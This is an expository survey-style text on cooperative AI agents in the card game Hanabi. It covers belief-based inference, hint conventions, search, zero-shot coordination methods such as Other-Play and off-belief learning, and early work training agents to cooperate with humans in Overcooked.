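$$P(f^a \mid u^a, \mathcal{B}_t, \hat\pi) \propto \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(f^a) = u^a]\; P(f^a \mid \mathcal{B}_t)$$

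The update rules out every hand for which the player would have done something else and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

For example, suppose Ben's newest card is equally likely to be a red 1, a blue 1, a red 4 or a blue 4. He also holds a green 3, and Ana can tell him either its colour or its rank. Taken literally, neither hint would tell him anything new about his newest card, because he already knows it is neither green nor a 3. But under the instruction, Ana should give the colour hint if the newest card is a 1 and the rank hint if it is a 4. When she gives the colour hint, the probability of each 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and the probability of each 4 falls to zero. If both 1s are playable, Ben can now safely play his newest card, even though he has received no literal hint about it.

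BAD has to use approximations in the full game because two players can start with about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands. It stores separate probabilities for each card instead of a probability for each combination. To update them, it draws 3,000 possible hands from the current belief during training, or 20,000 in the final test, and checks which fit the observed action.

Foerster and colleagues found that BAD's public belief had about 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than a belief based on card counts and the literal content of hints. The difference came from conventions, which are shared patterns of play that give an action a meaning beyond its literal effect. The easiest convention to recognise was that a red or yellow hint meant "play your newest card". The partner played that card as their next action in more than 80% of cases.

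David Wu, who wrote the rival program FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games and found that the agents also drew conclusions from what a partner didn't do. They protected a partner's newly drawn 5 so consistently that the partner could infer from almost any other action that its newest card was not a 5. This inference did not hold when the partner already had an obviously safe card to discard, because the newest card was then in no danger. Wu also found mistakes late in the game. In one, an agent gave a hint that made its partner's belief about a card less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4.

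### How exploration blurs a signal

Agents that learn by trial and error have to try actions that don't currently look best. A common method is to choose a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, the rest of the time. Hu and Foerster showed how this weakens the inferences a partner can make. If $u^*(c)$ is the greedy action when the hidden card is $c$, $|U|$ is the number of available actions and $B(c)$ is the belief before the action, then the belief after seeing action $u$ is

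$$P(c \mid u) \propto \left((1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u^*(c) = u] + \frac{\epsilon}{|U|}\right) B(c)$$

Suppose 10% of Ana's actions are now random choices between the two hints. She gives the colour hint with probability 0.95 if Ben's newest card is a 1 and 0.05 if it is a 4:

| Ben's belief about his newest card | Each of the two 1s | Each of the two 4s |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hint | 0.25 | 0.25 |
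| After a colour hint, no random actions | 0.50 | 0 |
| After a colour hint, 10% random | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| After a colour hint, 50% random | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After a colour hint, all random | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With 10% random actions, playing the card costs the team a life one time in twenty, even though Ana's policy is perfectly clear.

The problem is worse for signals that players rarely need. Suppose there are 20 possible actions and Ana reserves one for a situation that comes up once in a hundred turns. The signal would be completely reliable without exploration, but if 10% of her actions are random, it is right only about 65% of the time, because accidental signals are common relative to real ones. Partners then have less reason to act on the signal, which gives Ana less reason to send it. Bard and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which no one tries to communicate and no one listens,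 so no player can gain by changing alone.

BAD keeps its signals clear by randomly varying the coach's instructions instead of the players' individual actions. For example, the coach might reverse the earlier instruction, so that a player gives a colour hint for a 4 and a rank hint for a 1. Before the game, the players receive the same random seed, a number that makes their random choices identical, so they all know which instruction is being used. Ben can still decode the hint with certainty, and the team finds out whether the new code works better.

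Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, is a simpler solution. At each turn during training, the acting agent produces two actions. The game carries out the first, which may be random. The second is the greedy action, which has no effect on the game but goes to the partner's network as an extra input. In the example, Ben's network would learn from the hint Ana intended to give, while the game would continue from the one she actually gave. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the partner sees the greedy action and no longer needs the extra input. SAD also has no explicit belief, so a recurrent network has to learn what to remember from the history of the game.

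### Scores with two players and with five

Bard and colleagues released the Hanabi Learning Environment, a fast open-source version of the game. It tracks the hints each player has received, so agents don't have to learn to remember them. The researchers proposed two challenges, self-play and play with unfamiliar partners. They also set separate categories for agents that train on at most 100 million turns and agents with no training limit.

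The table shows average self-play scores from "The Hanabi Challenge":

| Agent | How it works | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Learned from 100 million turns | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | Learned from 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| SmartBot | Coded by hand | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| BAD | Learned, with a public belief | 23.92 | – |
| WTFWThat | Coded by hand, using a mathematical code | 19.45 | 24.89 |

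The researchers adapted two general reinforcement-learning methods, Rainbow and ACHA, to Hanabi. ACHA's network has a memory of the whole game, while Rainbow's has access only to the last action. After an estimated 100 CPU-years of training, ACHA scored slightly below a hand-written program in two-player games and eight points below the best hand-written program in five-player games. When the researchers trained 50 two-player agents with the same settings, about a third plateaued below 15 points.

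Bard and colleagues had no reliable human average to compare these scores with, partly because online players often abandon a game when a perfect score is no longer possible. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) used 80,699 logged human games as a baseline and found that the best language models it tested reached the lower quartile of human scores.

Bard and colleagues call BAD's lead over the other learned agents suggestive evidence that tracking beliefs helps, but Foerster and colleagues' own comparison gives a smaller estimate of the benefit. They trained two ordinary recurrent networks in the same framework for somewhat longer than BAD. The second also received more accurate card probabilities, which accounted for how hints about one card affect the others. Under a more generous scoring rule, which lets a team keep its points after losing its last life, the first network averaged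 23.62, the second 23.92 and BAD 24.17. BAD's lead over the second network suggests that inference from a partner's choices adds about a quarter of a point, though BAD's network also has a different design. The share of perfect games rose more clearly, from 47.5% for the second network to 58.6% for BAD.

Hu and Foerster's results also suggest that better general training methods account for much of the progress. Their best two-player SAD agent scored 24.08, a record at the time. But their best ordinary recurrent network, which had no special method for decoding actions, scored 23.97, also ahead of BAD. Hu and Foerster note that BAD was trained for the more generous scoring rule, which may have lowered its average under the strict one.

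Averages over 13 training runs show more clearly how much sharing the greedy action helps. With two players, SAD averaged 23.87, compared with 23.83 for the same network without the shared action, a difference about as large as the statistical uncertainty. With five players, it averaged 22.06, compared with 21.18. The small effect with two players is less surprising given how little the agents explored. Hu and Foerster ran many games in parallel at different exploration rates, none above 10%.

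Training the network to also predict hidden features of the game, such as its own cards, raised the best two-player score from 24.01 to 24.08 but lowered the best five-player score from 23.01 to 22.25. If these agents mainly lacked accurate beliefs about their own hands, we would expect this extra training to help with any number of players.

### One hint for four players

The best five-player Hanabi programs in 2019 treated the game as a problem of encoding information. They used a trick from puzzles in which each person must guess the colour of their own hat but can see everyone else's. HatBot, which plays the five-player game, is the easiest to follow. Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, so there are eight possible recommendations, numbered 0 to 7. The player giving the hint applies a fixed set of rules to the other four hands to work out a recommendation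 for each.

Suppose the recommendations are 3, 6, 0 and 5. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. There are also eight kinds of hint, because the player can tell any of the four others about either a colour or a rank. The player gives the hint that stands for 6. The first of the other players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they use the same rules to work out the recommendations 6, 0 and 5. These add up to 11, which leaves a remainder of 3. Their own recommendation must be 3, because adding it to that remainder gives 6. The other three players work out theirs in the same way, so all four learn what to do from one hint.

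WTFWThat uses a related code that conveys information about cards instead of recommended actions. With five players, it averages 24.89 points and gets a perfect score in 91.5% of games. With two players, it averages only 19.45, because each hint has one recipient and the code is much less effective.

These programs take account of who can see which cards, but the rules of the game settle that in advance. Because every hint has a fixed meaning, the programs don't need to infer what a partner believes or why the partner acted. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) says that this fixed convention makes them unsuitable for playing with people or other kinds of agents.

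### Searching during play

A trained agent can improve its choices further by simulating how the game might continue. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, used search to raise the two-player record from 24.08 to 24.61. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, explain how the method, called SPARTA, works. All players first agree on a policy, the blueprint $\pi_{\text{bp}}$. In the simpler version, one player may depart from it. For each action $a$, this player estimates

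$$Q(a) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim B}\left[R(h, a, \pi_{\text{bp}})\right]$$

Here $h$ is a possible state of the game, including the player's own hidden cards, and the player draws many such states from their belief $B$. $R$ is the number of points the team goes on to score if the player takes action $a$ and everyone then follows the blueprint. The player departs from the blueprint only if another action beats the blueprint's action by a set margin. Lerer and colleagues proved that search can't make the team do worse than the blueprint, apart from a bounded approximation error, and search improved every agent they tested.

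Ben needs to know Ana's policy to compute the belief $B$. If her policy would have her hint at a playable card in his hand and she discards instead, he can rule out the hands that contain one. This inference fails if Ana also searches, because she may have discarded for a reason that isn't part of the blueprint. When both players search, each has to reproduce the other's search. Ben can't see his own cards, so he has to repeat Ana's search for every hand he might hold. There can be about 10 million possible histories, and SPARTA has both players search only when few enough remain.

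SPARTA also can't find a pair of unusual moves that work only together, because it assumes that partners will return to the blueprint. The finesse is such a pair if the blueprint doesn't already include it, since Ana's hint is a mistake unless Ben responds in an unusual way. Fickinger and colleagues addressed this by briefly retraining the policy network during the game, using only public information so that both players could use the new policy. In principle each player could do this retraining independently, though in their experiments they ran it once and gave everyone the result. The method made little difference in the normal game, where scores were already close to the maximum, but it clearly beat SPARTA in a harder version with only two hint tokens.

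*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the best self-play results to date. A learned agent using this newer kind of search held the two-player record of 24.62. Hand-coded hat-guessing programs with added search still held the records for three to five players.

Exact beliefs take a lot of computation, so researchers have also trained networks to estimate them, as in *Learned Belief Search* (2021). *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes training such a network on an unlimited supply of the policy's self-play games. The network learns what an action implies about the hidden cards when that policy chose it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) still uses such a network, which predicts the hidden cards one at a time.

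### A reward for informing a partner

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) tried to build theory of mind into Rainbow more directly by giving agents two levels of belief as input. The first is the agent's belief about its own cards, based on hints and the cards it can see. For example, if a card is red and the only red cards unaccounted for are two 3s, two 4s and a 5, it is a 3 with probability 2/5.

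At the second level, the agent estimates what the partner believes about the partner's own cards. The partner can see the agent's hand and has ruled those cards out, but the agent can't see them. The agent therefore assumes it holds its most likely hand and repeats the calculation from the partner's point of view.

Fuchs and colleagues then added a reward for making the partner's belief more accurate. If $c_k$ is the partner's actual card in position $k$ and $\hat b_t$ is the agent's estimate of the partner's belief at time $t$, the reward in a two-player game is

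$$r_t = \sum_k \left[ W(c_k, \hat b_t) - W(c_k, \hat b_{t+1}) \right]$$

The function $W$ measures the distance between the belief and the truth, and the agent earns a reward when its action reduces this distance. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this reward counts relative to the game score.

The nested beliefs did not help by themselves. Agents improved on Rainbow only when they also received the reward:

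| Agent | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Beliefs about own cards | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| Beliefs about own cards and partners' beliefs | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

A comparison of the last two rows shows that representing partners' beliefs clearly raised the average only with four players. A reward weight of 2 worked best, and scores fell sharply when the weight exceeded 10. Fuchs and colleagues suspect that the agents with weights above 10 used up their tokens trying to reveal each other's cards and neglected to build the stacks. All the agents trained on only 100 million turns, so their scores are not comparable with those of BAD or SAD.

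The method also leaves out the inference that makes Hanabi interesting, because it calculates a partner's belief only from card counts and the literal content of hints. Agents are therefore rewarded for helping partners who infer nothing more from a hint. Suppose Ana gives Ben a red hint that, by convention, means "play your newest card". The reward includes what Ben learns about which of his cards are red, but not what he learns from the convention. In the finesse, Ana would be rewarded for telling Cleo about a 2, but not for letting Ben know that he holds the red 1.

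### A partner whose policy is already known

High scores in self-play are weak evidence of theory of mind because the partner's policy is already known. In the food-truck experiment, people had to infer what the student wanted and believed, whereas in Hanabi all players want the same thing. BAD also has access to exactly how its partner will respond to any hand, including the random choices made during training. Its Bayesian update therefore infers only the cards, which are the remaining unknowns.

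Learning to send and interpret signals is still a real achievement. BAD's conventions carried much of the information its players needed, and the agents developed them on their own, whereas WTFWThat's programmer wrote its code by hand. People who often play together also rely on shared conventions, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they lack theory of mind. But we can see people adjust when a new player joins. Riemer and colleagues call this adjustment functional theory of mind, and self-play gives an agent only one way of playing to adapt to.

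SmartBot assumes that all other players are also SmartBot. When that assumption is wrong, it can misinterpret a partner's moves and rule out every possible identity for one of its own cards. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair it with ACHA agents, SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's programmer had assumed no player would make, and after simple fixes the pair scored zero.

The learned agents also had trouble playing with one another. One ACHA agent used a colour hint to mean that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Agents that scored above 20 with copies of themselves did much worse when paired with agents from other training runs, and some scored almost nothing. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) still describes agents trained through self-play as typically playing badly with partners who don't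 share their conventions.

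## Why agents trained together fail with strangers, and how training was changed

Bard and colleagues tested how much their Hanabi agents depended on familiar partners. They took the ten best of their 50 independently trained ACHA agents and paired each with every other. The agents had the same network architecture and training settings, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Every pair played 1,000 games. Each agent averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply with the other agents, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner but their own copy. The same happened in four-player games when one agent joined three copies of another. Researchers now call this kind of test cross-play.

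The agents failed because their hint conventions clashed. In the run where a colour hint marked the fourth card for discarding, the partner discarded that card about 40% of the time after such a hint, whatever the colour. If that partner gets a colour hint from an agent that uses colours to point out playable cards, it may discard its fourth card instead of playing the right one. The opposite mistake, playing a card that was marked for discarding, is worse because the team can lose a life.

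Rainbow, the other learning method in the study, did not have this problem. Its separate runs learned nearly identical strategies, so Bard and colleagues included only one Rainbow agent in the test. Most of its hints named a rank and meant that the newest card was playable. The researchers suspect that the runs agreed for two reasons, neither of which involves understanding a partner. One is that Rainbow's memory covers only the last action, which leaves few strategies to choose from. The other is that agents lose nearly every game during early exploration, so all runs in effect start from the same estimates.

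These results add to the doubt that a high self-play score shows that an agent models other minds. A person who misreads a hint and loses a life will probably be more careful with the next one, but nothing in the agents' training rewarded such caution, because their partner's hints always meant what they expected. Still, the test was hard, since the agents could not learn from watching a new partner, and people also misunderstand each other when they have agreed on nothing beforehand.

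### Shuffling the colours

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked what designers could do about this in advance. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet in unfamiliar traffic. Each firm trains its cars alone and cannot tell the others what the cars have learned, but the firms can agree on a learning method. The problem is which method to choose.

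Their answer, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. If we swap red and blue everywhere in Hanabi, we get the same game. A red hint can therefore mean "play your newest card" just as well as a blue one can, and chance decides which of the two a pair of self-play agents adopts. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play looks for

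$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, they can only guess, and they average 0.1. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1. Two self-play agents that train together will settle on one of the nine, because it is worth more. Agents from separate runs will settle on the same one only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11.

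Under Other-Play, a relabelling can shuffle the nine equal levers but cannot move the odd one. If an agent chooses the odd lever with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$J_{\text{OP}} = 0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2$$

This is 0.11 when $p$ is 0 and 0.9 when $p$ is 1. In the experiment, run with 30 random seeds, Other-Play agents settled on the odd lever and earned 0.9 points with each other. Self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

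Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the labels have no shared meaning, so a method that might produce "always pull lever 3" is equally likely to produce "always pull lever 7". The designers should therefore choose the policy that scores best when each agent draws its labels at random. The result also assumes that the other designer uses Other-Play. An Other-Play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game earns nothing, because the self-play agent never pulls the odd lever.

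For Hanabi, the researchers randomly permuted the colours separately for each agent during training. When Ana gives Ben a red hint, he might see a green one, but the cards it refers to are also green in his version of the game. The hint still identifies the right cards, but the agents can't rely on a code in which red means "play". The researchers added the permutations to SAD, the method that shows partners each other's intended actions during training. They also tried the combination with an extra task in which the network predicts whether its own cards are playable, discardable or unknown. For each version, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

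| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so they do not reveal the large differences in cross-play. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, although the researchers had not added it for this purpose. They think it encouraged agents to act on the literal content of hints and on confident predictions.

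Other-Play shuffles the colours, so it can't remove a convention that treats them all alike. For example, one of the SAD agents trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which would clash with a convention in which any colour hint means "discard your first card". Agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly, but larger networks learned a wider range of strategies and cooperated less well.

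### Interpreting past actions as random

A player who wants to avoid private conventions of every kind could take hints literally. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call this grounded play. Their method trains a new policy $\pi_1$ from a fixed starting policy $\pi_0$. At every turn, the agent assumes that $\pi_0$ chose all the actions so far and that $\pi_1$ will choose all the actions to come. The value of its situation is

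$$V(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\; V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done, and $\tau$ is a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The first factor is the probability of that history if everyone has played $\pi_0$ so far, and the second is the expected score if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from then on.

At the first level, $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random. In the earlier example, Ben's newest card is equally likely to be a red 1, a blue 1, a red 4 or a blue 4, and Ana hints at the colour of his green 3. If she chose at random between the two hints about the green 3, her choice gives Ben no information about his newest card, so each possibility keeps its probability of 0.25. He learns only what the rules guarantee about the cards she pointed to.

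Ana keeps giving useful hints because she expects Ben to act sensibly on their literal content. A small game shows this. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right, loses 10 if he is wrong, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point.

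Self-play agents use the light as a code. In some runs it means "cat" and in others "dog", so agents from separate runs gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. An off-belief agent in Bob's role treats the light as random. A guess would then average zero, so he declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5. Removing the barrier earns a net 5 points (10 minus 5), more than Alice can get in any other way, and off-belief agents from every run learned to do it.

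Separate runs should agree in larger games too, because each starting policy $\pi_0$ leads to a single final policy. On the last turn, the belief about the hidden cards depends only on $\pi_0$, so every action has a fixed value. A softmax rule turns these values into fixed probabilities, so no ties have to be broken at random. This fixes the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start of the game.

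In Hanabi, the researchers approximate this with two networks. One learns to guess the hidden cards from games that $\pi_0$ has played, and the other learns the new policy. At each turn, the program draws a possible hand from the first network, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand, and trains the policy on the result. Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary agents given literal beliefs as inputs could still develop conventions on top of them. The agents that Fuchs and colleagues trained with beliefs as inputs had no protection against this.

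The method can then be repeated, so that level-2 agents interpret past actions as level-1 choices, level-3 agents interpret them as level-2 choices, and so on. If a partner passes up an action that looks good, a level-2 agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to take it. The table shows average scores over five training runs, along with those of Other-Play agents that had the same network design and the card-prediction task.

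| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |

The level-1 result matters for judging Hanabi as a test of theory of mind, because two agents that infer nothing from each other's choices can score almost 21 out of 25. The agents played roughly as the theory predicts. They knew the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28% they knew only the rank, but the cards the researchers inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. Agents at higher levels relied less on complete knowledge of a card and more on what a partner's behaviour implied.

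Hu and colleagues also tested the agents with partners trained by other methods. One partner, Rank Bot, was an Other-Play agent that used rank hints to point out playable cards. Another, Color Bot, received extra reward for colour hints early in training. Level-1 agents averaged 10.83 with Rank Bot and 13.21 with Color Bot. These scores are low, but they show that a player who ignores conventions can avoid the near-zero results of the ACHA agents. At level 4, the score with Color Bot rose to 21.78, while the score with Rank Bot peaked at level 2 and fell to 14.46 by level 4. Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 with Color Bot. They averaged 22.81 with Rank Bot, but Rank Bot came from one of their own five training runs.

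The promise of a single answer holds only when players take turns. If two players have to choose the same button at the same moment, neither has any past action to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can avoid this by having the program treat one player as moving first, but then they must also agree on the order. Training errors can also build up. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to differ at higher levels because some situations occurred too rarely for the agents to learn them well.

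### Training every level at once

The idea of building up levels of reasoning comes from behavioural game theory. In k-level reasoning, level 0 acts at random and each later level learns the best response to the level below. A k-level agent assumes that its partner plays at the level below for the whole game, while an off-belief agent assumes that level 0 chose the past actions but won't choose the future ones.

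This makes the first level much weaker. If Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options, removing the barrier loses her almost 5 points on average, so she ends the game for 1 point. In Hanabi, a random partner will waste any hint it receives and soon lose all three lives. When Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in 2020, the best of ten levels averaged only 6.87 in cross-play, and scores rose and fell from one level to the next.

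Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by training all five levels at the same time. The usual approach trains one level, freezes it and then trains the next. In their version, each level learned to play with the current version of the one below, and training ran for 24 hours.

| Schedule | Cross-play at level 5 | Level 5 with level 4 from the same run | Level 5 with level 4 from other runs |
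|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 17.17 | 22.77 | 17.04 |
| All levels together | 22.14 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

Under the usual schedule, level-5 agents learned habits peculiar to the level-4 agent they trained with. They lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with that agent, but in 19.8% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. In over 90% of these failures, the level-5 agent gave a positive value to the play that lost the last life and negative values to hints and discards that would have been safe. Its training had not prepared it for these situations. When all levels trained together, the failure rate with level-4 agents from other runs was 0.6%.

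A partner that is still learning changes from hour to hour, and at first it acts almost at random. An agent trained with all these versions can't rely on the exact habits of any one of them. To check this explanation, Cui and colleagues trained a network to guess hidden cards from the play of level-1 agents. Its error was 1.58 when it learned from the final version alone and 1.70 when it learned from a mixture of versions saved during training. The mixture's choices revealed less about the hidden cards, which pushes agents at the next level to rely more on the literal content of hints.

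Even with the old schedule, Cui and colleagues' agents scored far higher than the 2020 agents, so other details of the training must have contributed to the improvement along with the new schedule.

They also trained an agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy, with most of its games played with the top two levels. It averaged 23.29 in cross-play. It did better than level-4 off-belief agents with Rank Bot, averaging 17.01, but worse than them with Color Bot, averaging 17.62. Cui and colleagues suggest that this agent can adapt to its partner during a game. Its training gives it an incentive to adapt, since the levels play differently and it isn't told which one it is playing with. But it might instead have learned a single way of playing that suits all of them. We could test this by pairing it with a partner that switches levels halfway through a game and checking whether its play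 changes in response.

### Learning the relabellings

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. Hanabi's are obvious, but finding them in a large game can take more computation than anyone can afford, and many conventions don't depend on symmetries at all. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, address both problems by learning a broader set of relabellings. They no longer require a relabelling to leave the rules unchanged. It only has to turn good self-play policies into other good self-play policies:

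$$\Phi^{\text{ER}} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi_*\}$$

Here $\Pi_*$ is the set of the best self-play policies that still explore, so a relabelling also has to work after unusual moves. Suppose two agents can coordinate on either of two actions, which lead through different states but earn the same total reward. Swapping the actions changes the rules, so it isn't a symmetry of the game. But it turns one successful convention into the other, so Muglich and colleagues' definition includes it.

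Working independently, each designer trains six self-play agents in Hanabi. A program then picks a pair of actions to swap and trains a network to transform the observations so that the agents still score well. It tries 64 swaps and keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score. The designer then trains new agents with Other-Play, using these relabellings in place of known symmetries.

| Relabellings used in training | Self-play | Cross-play |
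|---|---|---|
| None | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| All 120 permutations of the colours | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned relabellings worked far better than the true symmetries here. However, Other-Play's score of 8.61 is much lower than the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues reported in 2020 with a different learning algorithm and the card-prediction task. The comparison therefore suggests that learned relabellings can make up for a base method that otherwise produces incompatible agents, but it doesn't show that they beat the best version of Other-Play.

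The results were less encouraging in Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game in which players have different information. Learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28. The gap narrowed mostly because the agents became much worse at working with copies of themselves. Muglich and colleagues tested only one kitchen layout.

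They also describe a game that Other-Play can't always solve. Two agents each choose a lever in two rounds, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. With three levers, they can repeat their choice if they matched and otherwise both switch to the lever that neither has tried. Other-Play finds this strategy, which averages 4/3 points if each match earns 1 point. With only two levers, agents that matched in the first round can match again if both repeat their choice or if both switch. These rules are equally good, but the agents fail to match if one repeats and the other switches. Renaming the levers can't turn "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play has no way to choose between the rules.

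### Different programs for the same method

Researchers usually test methods like Other-Play by running one program several times with different random seeds. The resulting agents may have more in common than agents from two firms that agreed to use Other-Play but each wrote their own program. For this reason, the 2020 Hanabi agents came from four network designs.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether the usual shortcut is misleading. They trained Other-Play agents in Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi for such tests. They made 22 versions of the program, varying details such as the type of memory, the number of layers, how the weights are initialized and whether the learning rate falls over time, and trained each version with eight seeds. They then dropped 11 versions that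 played poorly even with themselves.

The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with partners from the same version and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) with partners from other versions, so any real difference is probably small. For Other-Play in this game, testing with different seeds gave a good estimate of how well agents from different versions would coordinate.

This is encouraging for earlier results, but the evidence covers one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, as Wolski and colleagues acknowledge. The 22 versions also came from a single team that varied chosen details of the same program, whereas independent teams might interpret a method's description differently or make mistakes. Wolski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Forkel and colleagues, which found that two training settings affected how well agents trained without Other-Play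 coordinated across runs. One setting controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its actions random. Off-belief learning may be more sensitive to such details, because small errors at one level carry over to the next, but nobody has run the equivalent test for it.

### Compatibility without getting to know a partner

All four methods assume that the other designer uses the same method. They differ in what else the designers have to supply:

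| Method | What it needs | Best Hanabi cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | The game's symmetries | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning | A starting policy, a number of levels and a simulator that can start from an imagined hand | 23.76 |
| K-level reasoning with a best response | A starting policy and a number of levels | 23.29 |
| Expected return symmetries | A pool of self-play agents and a search for relabellings | 21.64 |

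The scores come from studies with different networks and algorithms, so small differences between them don't mean much.

Most of the improvement over self-play came from reducing how much agents need to understand their partners. Other-Play and its learned variant remove choices that separate runs would make differently. Level-1 off-belief agents go further and draw no conclusions from why a partner acted, yet they score 20.85 in cross-play, compared with 2.52 for SAD. The comparison is rough because the SAD agents had more varied networks, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

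The next three levels of off-belief learning add 2.91 points, and here the agents do something closer to theory of mind. They infer what a partner must have known from the action it chose, much as the Bayesian observer in the food-truck experiment infers what the student must have believed. But that observer learns what the particular student wants, while an off-belief agent interprets every partner as if it followed the policy one level down, however the partner has played so far. Even if Rank Bot gives the same kind of hint ten times in a game and means the same thing each time, the agent doesn't change how it interprets the hint. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that people often adapt to each other, and even introduce new conventions, during a game.

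Bard and colleagues had proposed a test that would reward this kind of learning. An agent receives recordings of ten games that its future partners played among themselves, then plays a single game in place of one of them. Its memory is wiped before the next trial. The agent could learn from the recordings, for example, that these players treat a colour hint as a request to discard the fourth card. Zero-shot coordination rules out such recordings by definition, so methods developed for it give agents no practice in learning from them.

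## Agents trained to work with people

An agent trained with Other-Play or off-belief learning is prepared for partners that learned the same way, but people learn differently. To prepare agents for human partners, some researchers train them alongside a policy that imitates recorded human play. Others train them with so many different artificial partners that a person's behaviour should resemble something they have already encountered.

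Both approaches began in a gridworld kitchen for two chefs, which researchers adapted from the video game Overcooked. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both then earn 20 points. Each chef can see the whole kitchen, so neither can hold a false belief about where an onion is, but neither can see what the other is about to do.

### Training with a clone of human play

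Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained why this success might not carry over to cooperation. In their competitive example, an agent that assumes its opponent is perfect expects 3 points, and gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, an agent that assumes its partner is perfect tries for 8 points, but both get only 1 when the human makes a mistake.

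To prepare agents for real human behaviour, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen. They split the games in half and trained a separate network on each half to predict a player's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. The agent trained with one clone, while the other served as a human proxy, taking the place of people in tests. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same position.

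The agent then learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the pair's expected reward $J$ with the clone's policy $\pi_{\text{BC}}$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; J(\pi, \pi_{\text{BC}})$$

Because the clone never changes, the other player amounts to randomness in the environment, which is the simple case He and colleagues described. The agent started in self-play and gradually moved on to games with the clone.

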